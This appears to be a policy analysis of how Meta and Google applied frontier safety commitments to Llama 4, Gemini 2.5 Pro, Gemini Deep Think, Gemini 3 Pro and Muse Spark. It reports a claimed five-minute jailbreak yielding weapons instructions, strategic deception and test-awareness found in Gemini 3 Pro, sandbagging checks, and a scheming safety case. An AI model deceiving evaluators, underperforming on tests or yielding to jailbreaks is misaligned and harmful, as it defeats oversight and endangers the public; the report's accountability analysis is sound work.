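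An advantage of open release is that researchers can strip a model's safeguards and see what it does at its worst, which a closed service normally prevents. Wan and colleagues had also published the automated parts of their hacking tests so that others could run them. But if an outside laboratory discovers after release that an open model helps people make weapons, Meta can improve its next model but cannot recall this one. Meta listed limited release to trusted partners as an option in its framework, and using it first would have brought in outside scrutiny while the company could still act on the results.

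### Llama 4 and its model card

On 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the public documents, reports that Meta only previewed Behemoth, a larger model it had used to train the other two, and later delayed it.

The model card for the pair, Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), briefly covers severe risks. Meta wrote that it had used evaluations, some designed by experts, to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but it did not report the results. On hacking, it wrote that it had identified the abilities an attacker would need and then tested Llama 4 and similar models on automating attacks, exploiting security flaws and automating harmful workflows. It concluded that the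 Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

Those tests closely match the framework's three hacking outcomes, so Meta's staff were probably working from it, although Meta never mentions the framework in the card. However, the conclusion does not show whether the framework allowed the release. A model that enables a catastrophic scenario is critical-risk, and Meta stops developing it. A model that falls short of that but still gives significant uplift is high-risk, and the framework bars its release. Meta did not state in the card whether Llama 4 gave significant uplift in hacking or weapons.

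The Llama 4 model card reports scores on more than a dozen ordinary benchmarks but none for dangerous abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Maverick scored 69.8, while Llama 3.1 405B had scored 49.0. Meta's framework listed graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry among the abilities that could help small groups make weapons. Meta therefore could not assume that the finding of no significant uplift from Llama 3 also applied to Llama 4, so the weapons results would have been worth publishing.

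Meta said in its framework that it planned to keep sharing information through research papers and model cards. It had published long research papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found none for Llama 4. The public thus learned less about dangerous-capability testing from the first major Llama release after the thresholds than from the last one before them. Some customers saw even less, because Microsoft's online catalogue page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, reproduces most of Meta's description of the hacking tests but omits the conclusion.

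The *Meta Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, gives Meta one point or none for each of many kinds of disclosure. Meta earned points for publishing its risk thresholds and listing the risks it had considered. It earned no points for disclosing the results of its risk evaluations, naming any outside body that tested the model before release, or showing how well its mitigations worked.

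### What a missing tier leaves open

Meta did not publish a risk tier for Llama 4. This broke no explicit promise, because Meta's framework did not require it to publish one. The framework allows Meta to release only moderate-risk models, so readers can infer from the release that Meta rated Llama 4 moderate only if they assume Meta followed the framework. That inference therefore can't show whether Meta followed it.

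Meta may instead have decided that the framework didn't apply to Llama 4. The framework's opening section covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, but the definitions at the end cover only models that exceed them. Under the narrower wording, Meta could release a model as capable as its best rivals without rating it. Staff may also have first rated Llama 4 high and then lowered the rating after refusal training, but the lower rating would then hold only until users removed that training. Or Meta may never have assigned a tier. The public documents are consistent with all of these possibilities.

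Llama 4 was probably a moderate-risk model by Meta's definitions. Those definitions are based on what a model adds to existing tools, and capable models from several companies were already available in April 2025. This inference comes mainly from the wording of the thresholds and the state of the market, and very little from what Meta disclosed about its tests.

Meta's licence placed one visible restriction on the release by withholding rights to the Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the European Union. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the models. The restriction is poor evidence that a risk threshold had affected the launch, because a dangerous ability would be just as dangerous outside Europe.

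Meta's framework therefore had no visible effect on the release of Llama 4. This counts little against the framework, which allowed Meta to release a moderate-risk model, but the launch did not test it. If Meta had published the model's risk tier and the reasons for it, researchers could have downloaded the weights and checked whether they agreed, which would have made better use of the openness Meta was defending.

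## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the UK lawmakers' complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card eleven days before Meta released Llama 4 with a thin one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger model, scoring 84.0 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 69.8 for Llama 4 Maverick. Five months later, a group of UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

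### From the launch to the letter

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". In its launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google offered the model to subscribers in the Gemini app and to anyone using Google AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. Within days it had opened the model to everyone else, and its monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, lists the model as "available to all Gemini users". According to TIME, hundreds of millions of people were on the free version.

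On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that, a week after the spokesperson's statement, Google had still not published the report or answered their question about whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its US counterpart had evaluated the model. Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini.

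Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. It mostly covers training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Google reported that the model broke its content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave no results on weapons or hacking and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told them that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

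Google published the missing results on 28 April, 34 days after the launch, in an expanded 17-page model card. It found that the model had not reached any critical capability level (CCL), though it had reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google released a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June, around the time it made a final version of the model generally available.

On 29 August PauseAI UK, an activist group, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Some sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. The group's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

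### The charges and the Seoul text

The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments in three areas: testing before deployment, public reporting and the disclosure of government involvement. The wording of the commitments supports some of these charges more strongly than others.

The signatories wrote that Google had promised safety tests "before deploying" a model, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". Paragraph I of the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments commits companies, without qualification, to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The commitment on outside evaluation is much weaker. Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies those governments approve. The text defines a home government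 as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Google could therefore launch a model that the UK AISI had never seen and still comply with paragraph I, provided it had assessed the risks itself.

Google treats outside tests of dangerous capabilities as optional. In a statement on the OECD's transparency website, it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs another signal of how close a model is to a CCL. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers made a firmer promise to let AISI test their systems before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided access.

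The charge about public reporting is based on paragraph VII, in which companies agree to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the other commitments. In the preamble, they also promise to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Neither passage sets a deadline, so Google can argue that it complied by publishing in April and June.

The signatories would have had a stronger case under the 2023 White House commitments, which they did not cite. In those commitments, Google agreed that its reports should include the results of dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to be covered. The duty to report applied to public releases, and Google had released the model publicly.

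The signatories' strongest case rests on Paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments", take part in assessing their models' risks. Given the words "if at all", Google could have complied by saying that no government had tested the model, but it left the question unanswered from April until late August. The technical report describes outside testing at some length but doesn't name the testers, and it mentions only civil society and commercial organisations.

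When TIME asked about the letter, a Google spokesperson finally said that the company had shared the model with AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said that AISI received the model only after the 25 March release.

A defender of Google could reply that paragraph VIII asks for a general account of how a company works, not a list of testers for every model. The technical report roughly meets that standard for private testers but not for governments, which journalists had asked about directly. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and the explicit terms of paragraph VIII. The letter does not draw that distinction, and its broader accusation fits the evidence less closely.

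### What "experimental" meant

Google said in its defence that it had tested the model internally before launch. Doshi said an experimental release was meant to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish a card when the model went into production. In the April card, Google added that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available. In August it said it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model.

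The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploying", so Google had some room to argue that an experimental release did not count. The argument is reasonable for small trials. A company that gives an unfinished model to a few hundred testers expects to change it, so a full report on each version would soon be out of date. Staged release also depends on being able to treat a small trial differently from a launch.

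However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in a small trial for a few days at most. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", and under the Seoul commitments they are right. The commitments exist to prevent severe harm, and the chance of misuse depends on who can use a model and what it can do, not on its label. Google AI Studio also let users turn down or switch off the safety filters, according to *Gemini 2.5*.

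The experimental model was the same one that Google renamed and documented after the public had been using it for three weeks. Google ran the benchmarks in the 16 April card on the 25 March experimental version. The 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* explains in a footnote that the model Google had been calling "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)".

Google's defence is also inconsistent about whether it released the model on 25 March. On 2 April, it reassured Fortune by referring to "pre-release testing", which treats 25 March as the release date. A day later, Doshi explained the missing model card by saying that the real launch was still to come.

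If other companies adopted this reading, they could avoid reporting altogether by never removing the label. Google has already come close to this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its published cards, lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but not Gemini 2.0 Pro, with a note that Google released Pro "as an experimental model only". The plan for one report per model family leaves another gap. Bankston pointed out that Google might never publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

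### Late reporting, late testing and the case for waiting

Critics of the launch tended to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that Google reported late, that it tested late, and that it should have held the model back.

The evidence clearly supports the claim about reporting. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model for about a month before Google published any results on weapons or hacking. Google broke no stated deadline, and its rivals were no better. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and that Elon Musk's xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July. But Google said on 3 April that it had already run its safety tests, so it could have published at least a summary at launch.

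The claim about testing is harder to settle, because Google ran several kinds of test. Its "assurance evaluations", in which staff outside the development team check areas such as child safety and hateful content, took place before launch, and no evidence contradicts this. Outside testing came later. AISI received the model after 25 March. The groups described in the technical report spent "a number of weeks" testing a version labelled 05-06, which Google released in early May, but did not test the final version.

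It is unclear when Google ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities. In the 16 April card, it listed them among activities "held prior to release". By 9 May it had dropped those words, perhaps only because the card now covered two versions of the model, one of which had gone through only some of the tests. Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the new model would probably stay below every CCL. If a model does not reach the alert threshold for a CCL, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests will not reach that CCL.

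This suggests that Google approved the launch at least partly because of tests on an older model. The method has some logic, and its prediction was correct here, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold but no CCL. But Google's rule also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability. Google wrote in the technical report that it ran its full set of tests because the model "showed marked improvements across the board". It had advertised those improvements on launch day, so it already had that reason to test before the public had the model. Bankston thought the April model card might be thin because Google had not finished testing, or because it had finished and was withholding the results until a full release. The test dates would show which explanation is correct, but Google has not published them.

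Google researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026), six people examined the safety case part-time for three months and also read Google's framework and the model card. They could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. Google had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version leaves the question open.

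Google may have launched the model without relying on the safety case and still broken no rule, because its current framework requires one only for a model at a CCL. But the review shows how little even specialists can learn about the reasons for a release. Barrett and colleagues praised the safety case as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, yet it did not identify the decision it was meant to support. They also noted that some abilities that would help a model scheme, such as awareness of its own situation, make it a more useful product, so developers are working to increase them. This is a problem for Google's reliance on older tests, because a reassuring result from one model may not hold for long.

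The evidence for holding the model back is the weakest of the three. Google's results gave no reason to stop the release under its own rules. The March version solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks in a set of hacking tasks drawn from real attacks. Google set the hard tasks at the level of an experienced professional. A later version solved 6, although Google let it try each task up to 50 times and may have given the March version fewer attempts. Experts found that some of the model's answers about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were precise and potentially usable, but that it did not consistently get a user through the most difficult steps.

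Google responded to the hacking alert by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. It could have done both without delaying the launch, so earlier testing would probably have changed its preparations but not the launch date. The signatories made requests about definitions, timetables and disclosure, but did not ask for a delay.

If Google launched the model before the tests were complete, it should have waited a few weeks, even though the model turned out to be acceptable. Paragraph I commits companies to find this out before launch, and Google could not have known the results of tests it had not run.

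The published results were also less settled than "CCL not reached" suggests. RE-Bench tests whether a model can do the work of an AI researcher. In one passage of the 9 May card, Google wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average. A corrected table in the same card gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 equals a good human-written solution. Google had recalculated the score using METR's method, which credits a model with the best of several runs. In the later technical report, the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones, depending on the task.

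Google concluded that the model was still below its alert threshold. It had set the threshold above human performance because it expected these short tasks to be especially easy for AI systems. Google has not published the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it or whether Google set it before seeing the scores.

The Seoul commitments had no visible effect on when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro or who could use it. They may have led Google to do some of the testing, which its framework requires, but the results came out too late to influence anyone's view of the launch.

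### Safety reports since the letter

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model card is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, and the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in a post that day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which contains the detailed results on dangerous capabilities, came out the same day or later that month. Google had taken 34 days to publish the equivalent results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

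Google also seems to have improved the order of its testing. It wrote that it runs its early-warning tests for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", which leaves much less room for an experimental exception. Outside groups tested a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and their findings contributed to Google's decision that the model had reached no CCL. This time, Google had outside evidence when it judged whether the model was fit to deploy. However, in its sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google still refers to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)" and does not say when they did the work.

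The record for the Gemini 4 models is less clear. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and its index of model cards gives 13 October as the date of the Argon card. That is when Google last updated the card, so the first version may be older, and the date does not establish whether users had the model before Google published the card. Selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon by 28 October, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. A version of the index that includes a card from 5 November has no entry for Carbon. This is weak evidence of a delay, because Google may have published its safety findings elsewhere or added a card later.

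Carbon also shows a gap in the lawmakers' request. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once it is "publicly accessible". A model available only to vetted users does not meet that definition, however capable it is, so Google could adopt the definition and still not have to publish a report during a staged release.

The letter probably had little to do with the quicker reports. Google published a new version of its framework on 22 September 2025, less than four weeks after the letter, and must have been working on it before the letter arrived. The Gemini 3 Pro report also refers to "systemic risk" and "risk acceptance criteria", terms used in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, and those rules are at least as likely an explanation. The press had also been criticising Google about the missing card since April. Only Google's disclosure about AISI, which it made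 to TIME after months of avoiding the question, can be traced to the letter with some confidence.

Google replied on the day of the letter but addressed none of its requests. A spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This was accurate, but readers who did not know when AISI received the model could easily have assumed that AISI checked it before the launch.

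PauseAI UK's page for the letter records no later answer. Google has moved towards some of what the lawmakers wanted, since it published Gemini 3 Pro's card on launch day and linked its tests to the first external deployment. But the lawmakers had asked for a published definition of deployment, a timetable for reports on all future models, and, for each release, the testers' names and the dates of their work. Neither Google's reply nor the Gemini 3 Pro report commits the company to any of these, so it could return to its March 2025 practice without breaking a specific promise.

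## Gemini Deep Think, a warning threshold reached and a launch held for safety tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing any results on dangerous abilities. It was more careful with Deep Think, an optional mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem. In May 2025 and again in November, Google announced a Deep Think mode and said it would do more safety testing before subscribers could use it.

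Deep Think generates many ideas in parallel, then compares, revises and combines them before it answers. This takes more computing power but gives better results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google had also given extra training, scored 34.8%. Tests of an ordinary Gemini model can therefore understate what its Deep Think version can do.

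### A weapons warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google previewed the Deep Think mode on 20 May 2025 at its annual conference. In its post for the event, *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was taking extra time for "more frontier safety evaluations" and would give the mode to trusted testers first. It released Deep Think on 1 August, 73 days later, to subscribers of its premium plan, Google AI Ultra.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published the same day, contains the test results. The most serious result was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under the framework then in force, a model reached the first critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN if it could significantly assist an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing that attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

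Google first tested Deep Think with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to help an attacker much, but a high score proves little, because an attack takes more than knowledge of facts. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every benchmark Google reported. Specialists then read its answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These were often more detailed than earlier models' answers but, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps.

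Because of these early results, Google brought in eight internal and seven external experts. They worked through specific attack scenarios and considered what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. Google asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

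Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, mainly because of this exercise and the model's general abilities. Google did not publish the experts' estimates.

Google added that it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL itself, and said it needed further study to decide. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had crossed a "critical threshold" in some areas, which goes further than Google's finding. In hacking, the model remained at the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. It solved only 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in one set, and Google judged it below the hacking CCL.

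### Why Google released it anyway

Google added safeguards without waiting to find out whether the model had reached the weapons CCL, and wrote a safety case arguing that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. In the card, Google also named the council as the body that made release decisions, a detail missing from its current framework.

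The approach is reasonable. If safeguards are strong enough for a model at the CCL, they are also strong enough for one just below it, so Google can release the model while continuing to study it. Google set up protections to block answers that would materially help with an attack. A monitoring system reviewed conversations afterwards, first automatically and then with human reviewers, including weapons specialists, and Google could close abusive accounts. Google reasoned that building such a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, giving it many chances to notice.

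The case for release therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked, and Google published little evidence of this. It said that red teams continually tested the safeguards but did not say how often the teams got past them. When subscribers got the model, outside groups had delivered only interim results on weapons and hacking and were still testing it for deception. In November, Google DeepMind reported that later analysis had confirmed the model was below the weapons CCL, but it gave no details of that analysis.

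This launch meets most of the tests for crediting a commitment. The framework was already public, a documented finding led Google to act, and Google cited the framework at the time. No other explanation accounts for the weapons safeguards as well as the framework does. The safeguards may also have inconvenienced customers, since the model refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google did not say that the weapons safeguards were responsible. However, Google described the safeguards as "planned", so it may already have been preparing them, and the alert may only have determined when it used them. Even so, Google changed how it launched the model, and the framework deserves most of the credit.

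The 73-day wait is weaker evidence, because Google had never announced a release date and might have spent the summer improving the model even without safety tests. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes the August version as a significant improvement on the one announced in May, and says it incorporated feedback from testers. The August version was a faster variant of a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but took hours to solve hard problems.

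Google gave subscribers a fixed number of prompts a day, which controlled computing costs, but it also listed its rate limits among the measures that made it harder to extract dangerous information. It did not open Deep Think to developers in general, saying it first wanted trusted testers to assess how usable the mode was for developers.

### What Google found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google changed the weapons threshold before it assessed its next major model. Under version 3 of its framework, a model reaches the CCL if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Including better-resourced attackers probably makes the threshold easier to reach, because they need less help, but the severe-harm requirement probably makes it harder, since a model can contain a lot of knowledge about weapons without making an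 attack much more likely.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold for weapons, even though it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a benchmark about cloning DNA. Google DeepMind described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and its evidence gives this some support. Google's experts found that the model mostly saved attackers time by collecting public information, and outside testers found that it gave people with less technical training little help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without AI models, although the Gemini model in that trial was the older 2.5 Pro. But Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the threshold under the old definition, so outsiders can't tell how much the new definition affected the result.

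The hacking results were more worrying and put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each of which tests one step of an attack, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google had given it extra tools, including web search, so the comparison with older models is not exact.

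Google relied on a newer set of 13 challenges to show that the model was still below the CCL. Each simulates a whole attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. This is good evidence that the model could not carry out a realistic attack by itself. It is weaker evidence that it was below the CCL, which concerns how much a model helps human attackers, because a skilled person could take over where the model got stuck. Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got.

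Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting covertly, passing 1 of 4 tests, and at understanding its own situation, passing 3 of 11. In some transcripts the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. This could undermine the tests if a model underperformed on purpose, but Google looked for such behaviour and found none.

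Google judged the model acceptable and released it on 18 November 2025, adding it to its search engine the same day. It also rolled the model out to all users of the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users, according to Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

### The jailbreak claims

Within two weeks, Aim Intelligence, a South Korean company that tests AI systems, said it had jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. The company said this took five minutes, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025). The model then gave instructions that the testers called "viable" for making the smallpox virus, and built a website explaining how to make sarin gas and explosives. Google had not commented when the article appeared on 1 December.

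The claim is plausible but hard to assess. Gizbot noted that the testers had published neither their prompts nor their full results, so other specialists could not check whether the instructions would work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks and said that resistance to them had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but remained an open research problem.

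*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to write persuasive messages on harmful topics, including mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had scored better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the main measure of text safety in Google's automated tests, so those tests evidently missed some kinds of harmful request.

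A successful jailbreak would not by itself show that Google was wrong to release Gemini 3 Pro. Google mainly argued that the model lacked the ability to add severe harm, and it described the weapons safeguards as a precaution. If the argument is correct, an attacker who gets past the safeguards still won't get enough help to cause severe harm. But Google could not rule out a dangerous ability in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so it relied on the safeguards to make that release acceptable. An equally easy jailbreak of that model would have undermined the case for releasing it, although Google's monitoring might still have caught someone who kept returning for help.

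### Sixteen days for Gemini 3 Deep Think

On the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it also announced Gemini 3 Deep Think but did not release it. The company said it was "taking extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers" and would offer the mode to Ultra subscribers "in the coming weeks". *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced the release on 4 December, 16 days later.

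Google has published very little about what it did in that time. It added two sentences to the Gemini 3 Pro model card, one on ordinary safety tests and one on frontier safety tests, both saying that results with Deep Think were consistent with its original assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. It gave no scores and did not say who outside the company had tested the mode. In the November announcement, it named AISI among those with early access, and Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its independent assessors, but it was describing Gemini 3 in general.

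Google also did not report any change to Deep Think as a result of the tests. It gave the same scores in November and December on both Humanity's Last Exam (41.0%) and ARC-AGI-2 (45.1%), a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles. Google may have reused the November figures, and it could have added filters without affecting the scores. But no public evidence suggests that the extra testing led to a new safeguard or narrower access.

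Google gave everyone the base model, which was over the alert threshold for hacking, but held back Deep Think, which was for a small number of paying customers. The most likely explanation is that it had finished testing only the base model. Deep Think had probably improved enough to need new tests under Google's framework, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google also had reason for concern because the previous Deep Think was the first Gemini model to set off the weapons alert.

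Limited computing capacity could also explain the delay. Li reported in *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* that answers usually took a few minutes. Google was launching Gemini 3 Pro across its products at the same time and might have wanted to see how much capacity was left. But it could have controlled demand with a daily limit, as it had in August, and only people paying $250 a month would have had access anyway.

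Google advertised Deep Think as a benefit of its premium Ultra plan, so the restriction to Ultra subscribers should not count as a safety measure. The plan explains the timing of the release less well. Announcing the mode early also had commercial value, because Google could publish its best scores on the day Gemini 3 attracted the most attention. If Google had waited to announce the mode until the tests were complete, nobody outside the company would have noticed a delay.

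Google's framework seems to deserve partial credit for the hold, which meets some of the tests for attribution. The framework was already public, and the company gave safety as its reason before the wait began. But no alarming result triggered the hold, the 16-day wait did Google little harm, and the company had not promised an earlier date. The framework's testing requirement probably caused a short delay, but its danger thresholds had no visible effect, since the mode reached subscribers in the form Google had announced.

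### The February upgrade

Google did not announce a similar wait for its next version of Deep Think, which improved much more. 9to5Google (2026) reported on 12 February that the upgrade was available to Ultra subscribers. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 45.1% in December. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced that selected researchers, engineers and businesses could also get access through the company's developer service for the first time. The only early testers it mentioned had tried the mode on scientific and engineering work, and it reported no safety results.

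Google may have tested the upgrade before announcing it, which would be better practice than announcing first and would leave no visible delay. Google DeepMind published safety results for Deep Think later that month in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about a week after the upgrade, and Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Google ran its full evaluation mainly in Deep Think mode and found that the model reached the alert threshold only for hacking, where it remained below the CCL. Google did not give the test dates, so it is unclear whether the tests came before subscribers got the upgrade.

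The hacking results also suggest that Deep Think is not always the more dangerous version. Once Google took computing costs into account, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a great deal of computing power, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. Google's hacking threshold largely concerns whether AI makes serious attacks cheaper, so an expensive mode that is no better at hacking adds little risk. The results for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, suggest that Deep Think could be more dangerous. In Deep Think mode, the new model almost always passed three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had passed consistently. Google did not report the new model's results on these tests without Deep Think, so the improvement may have come from the model rather than the mode.

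## Muse Spark, a high-risk finding and closed weights

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think although it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. In April 2026 Meta had a similar doubt about its new model, Muse Spark, and resolved it by classifying the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta then added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the risk enough, and released the model on 8 April without publishing its weights.

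Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit then less than a year old. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from the open Llama models. The public could use it only through Meta AI, the company's assistant. On launch day, Meta presented its rewritten framework and a safety report on the model in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

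The framework is dated 7 April, one day before the launch. The published version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is more than 150 pages long, is dated 28 April. If no earlier version appeared, people used the model for 20 days before they could read the evidence. Google took longer to publish its evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's report was far more detailed than the model card for Llama 4.

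### The weapons tests

Meta's threat models for chemical and biological weapons cover three catastrophic outcomes: small groups with low or moderate skill making known weapons, well-resourced experts producing agents as harmful as the worst that already exist, and the development of new biological weapons. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario leading to these outcomes. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose a similar danger for new biological weapons, but it put off a full assessment of that outcome until a future release requires one.

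The first group of tests measured skills useful in both legitimate science and weapons work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the expert baseline and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, Muse Spark scored 87.3% and Maverick 64.7%. These comparisons partly filled a gap, because Meta had published no such scores when it released Maverick a year earlier.

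Since high scores on such tests prove little about real attacks, Meta also worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks based on where real attackers tend to get stuck. The tasks covered making chemical agents, obtaining and producing biological ones, and practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta used a version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training, and added instructions that discouraged it from refusing. Another AI model marked the answers against experts' scoring guides. An answer that earned half the points counted as "possibly enabling", and one that earned 70% as "likely enabling".

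Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could make attacks easier. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to an attack, and classed the model as high risk.

The scores may be too low or too high. Muse Spark had no web search or other tools, so Meta treated the results as a lower bound. But the scoring guides listed critical failures, and Meta left these out of the published results because its experts could not agree on how to define them. An answer could therefore earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that some experts considered critical.

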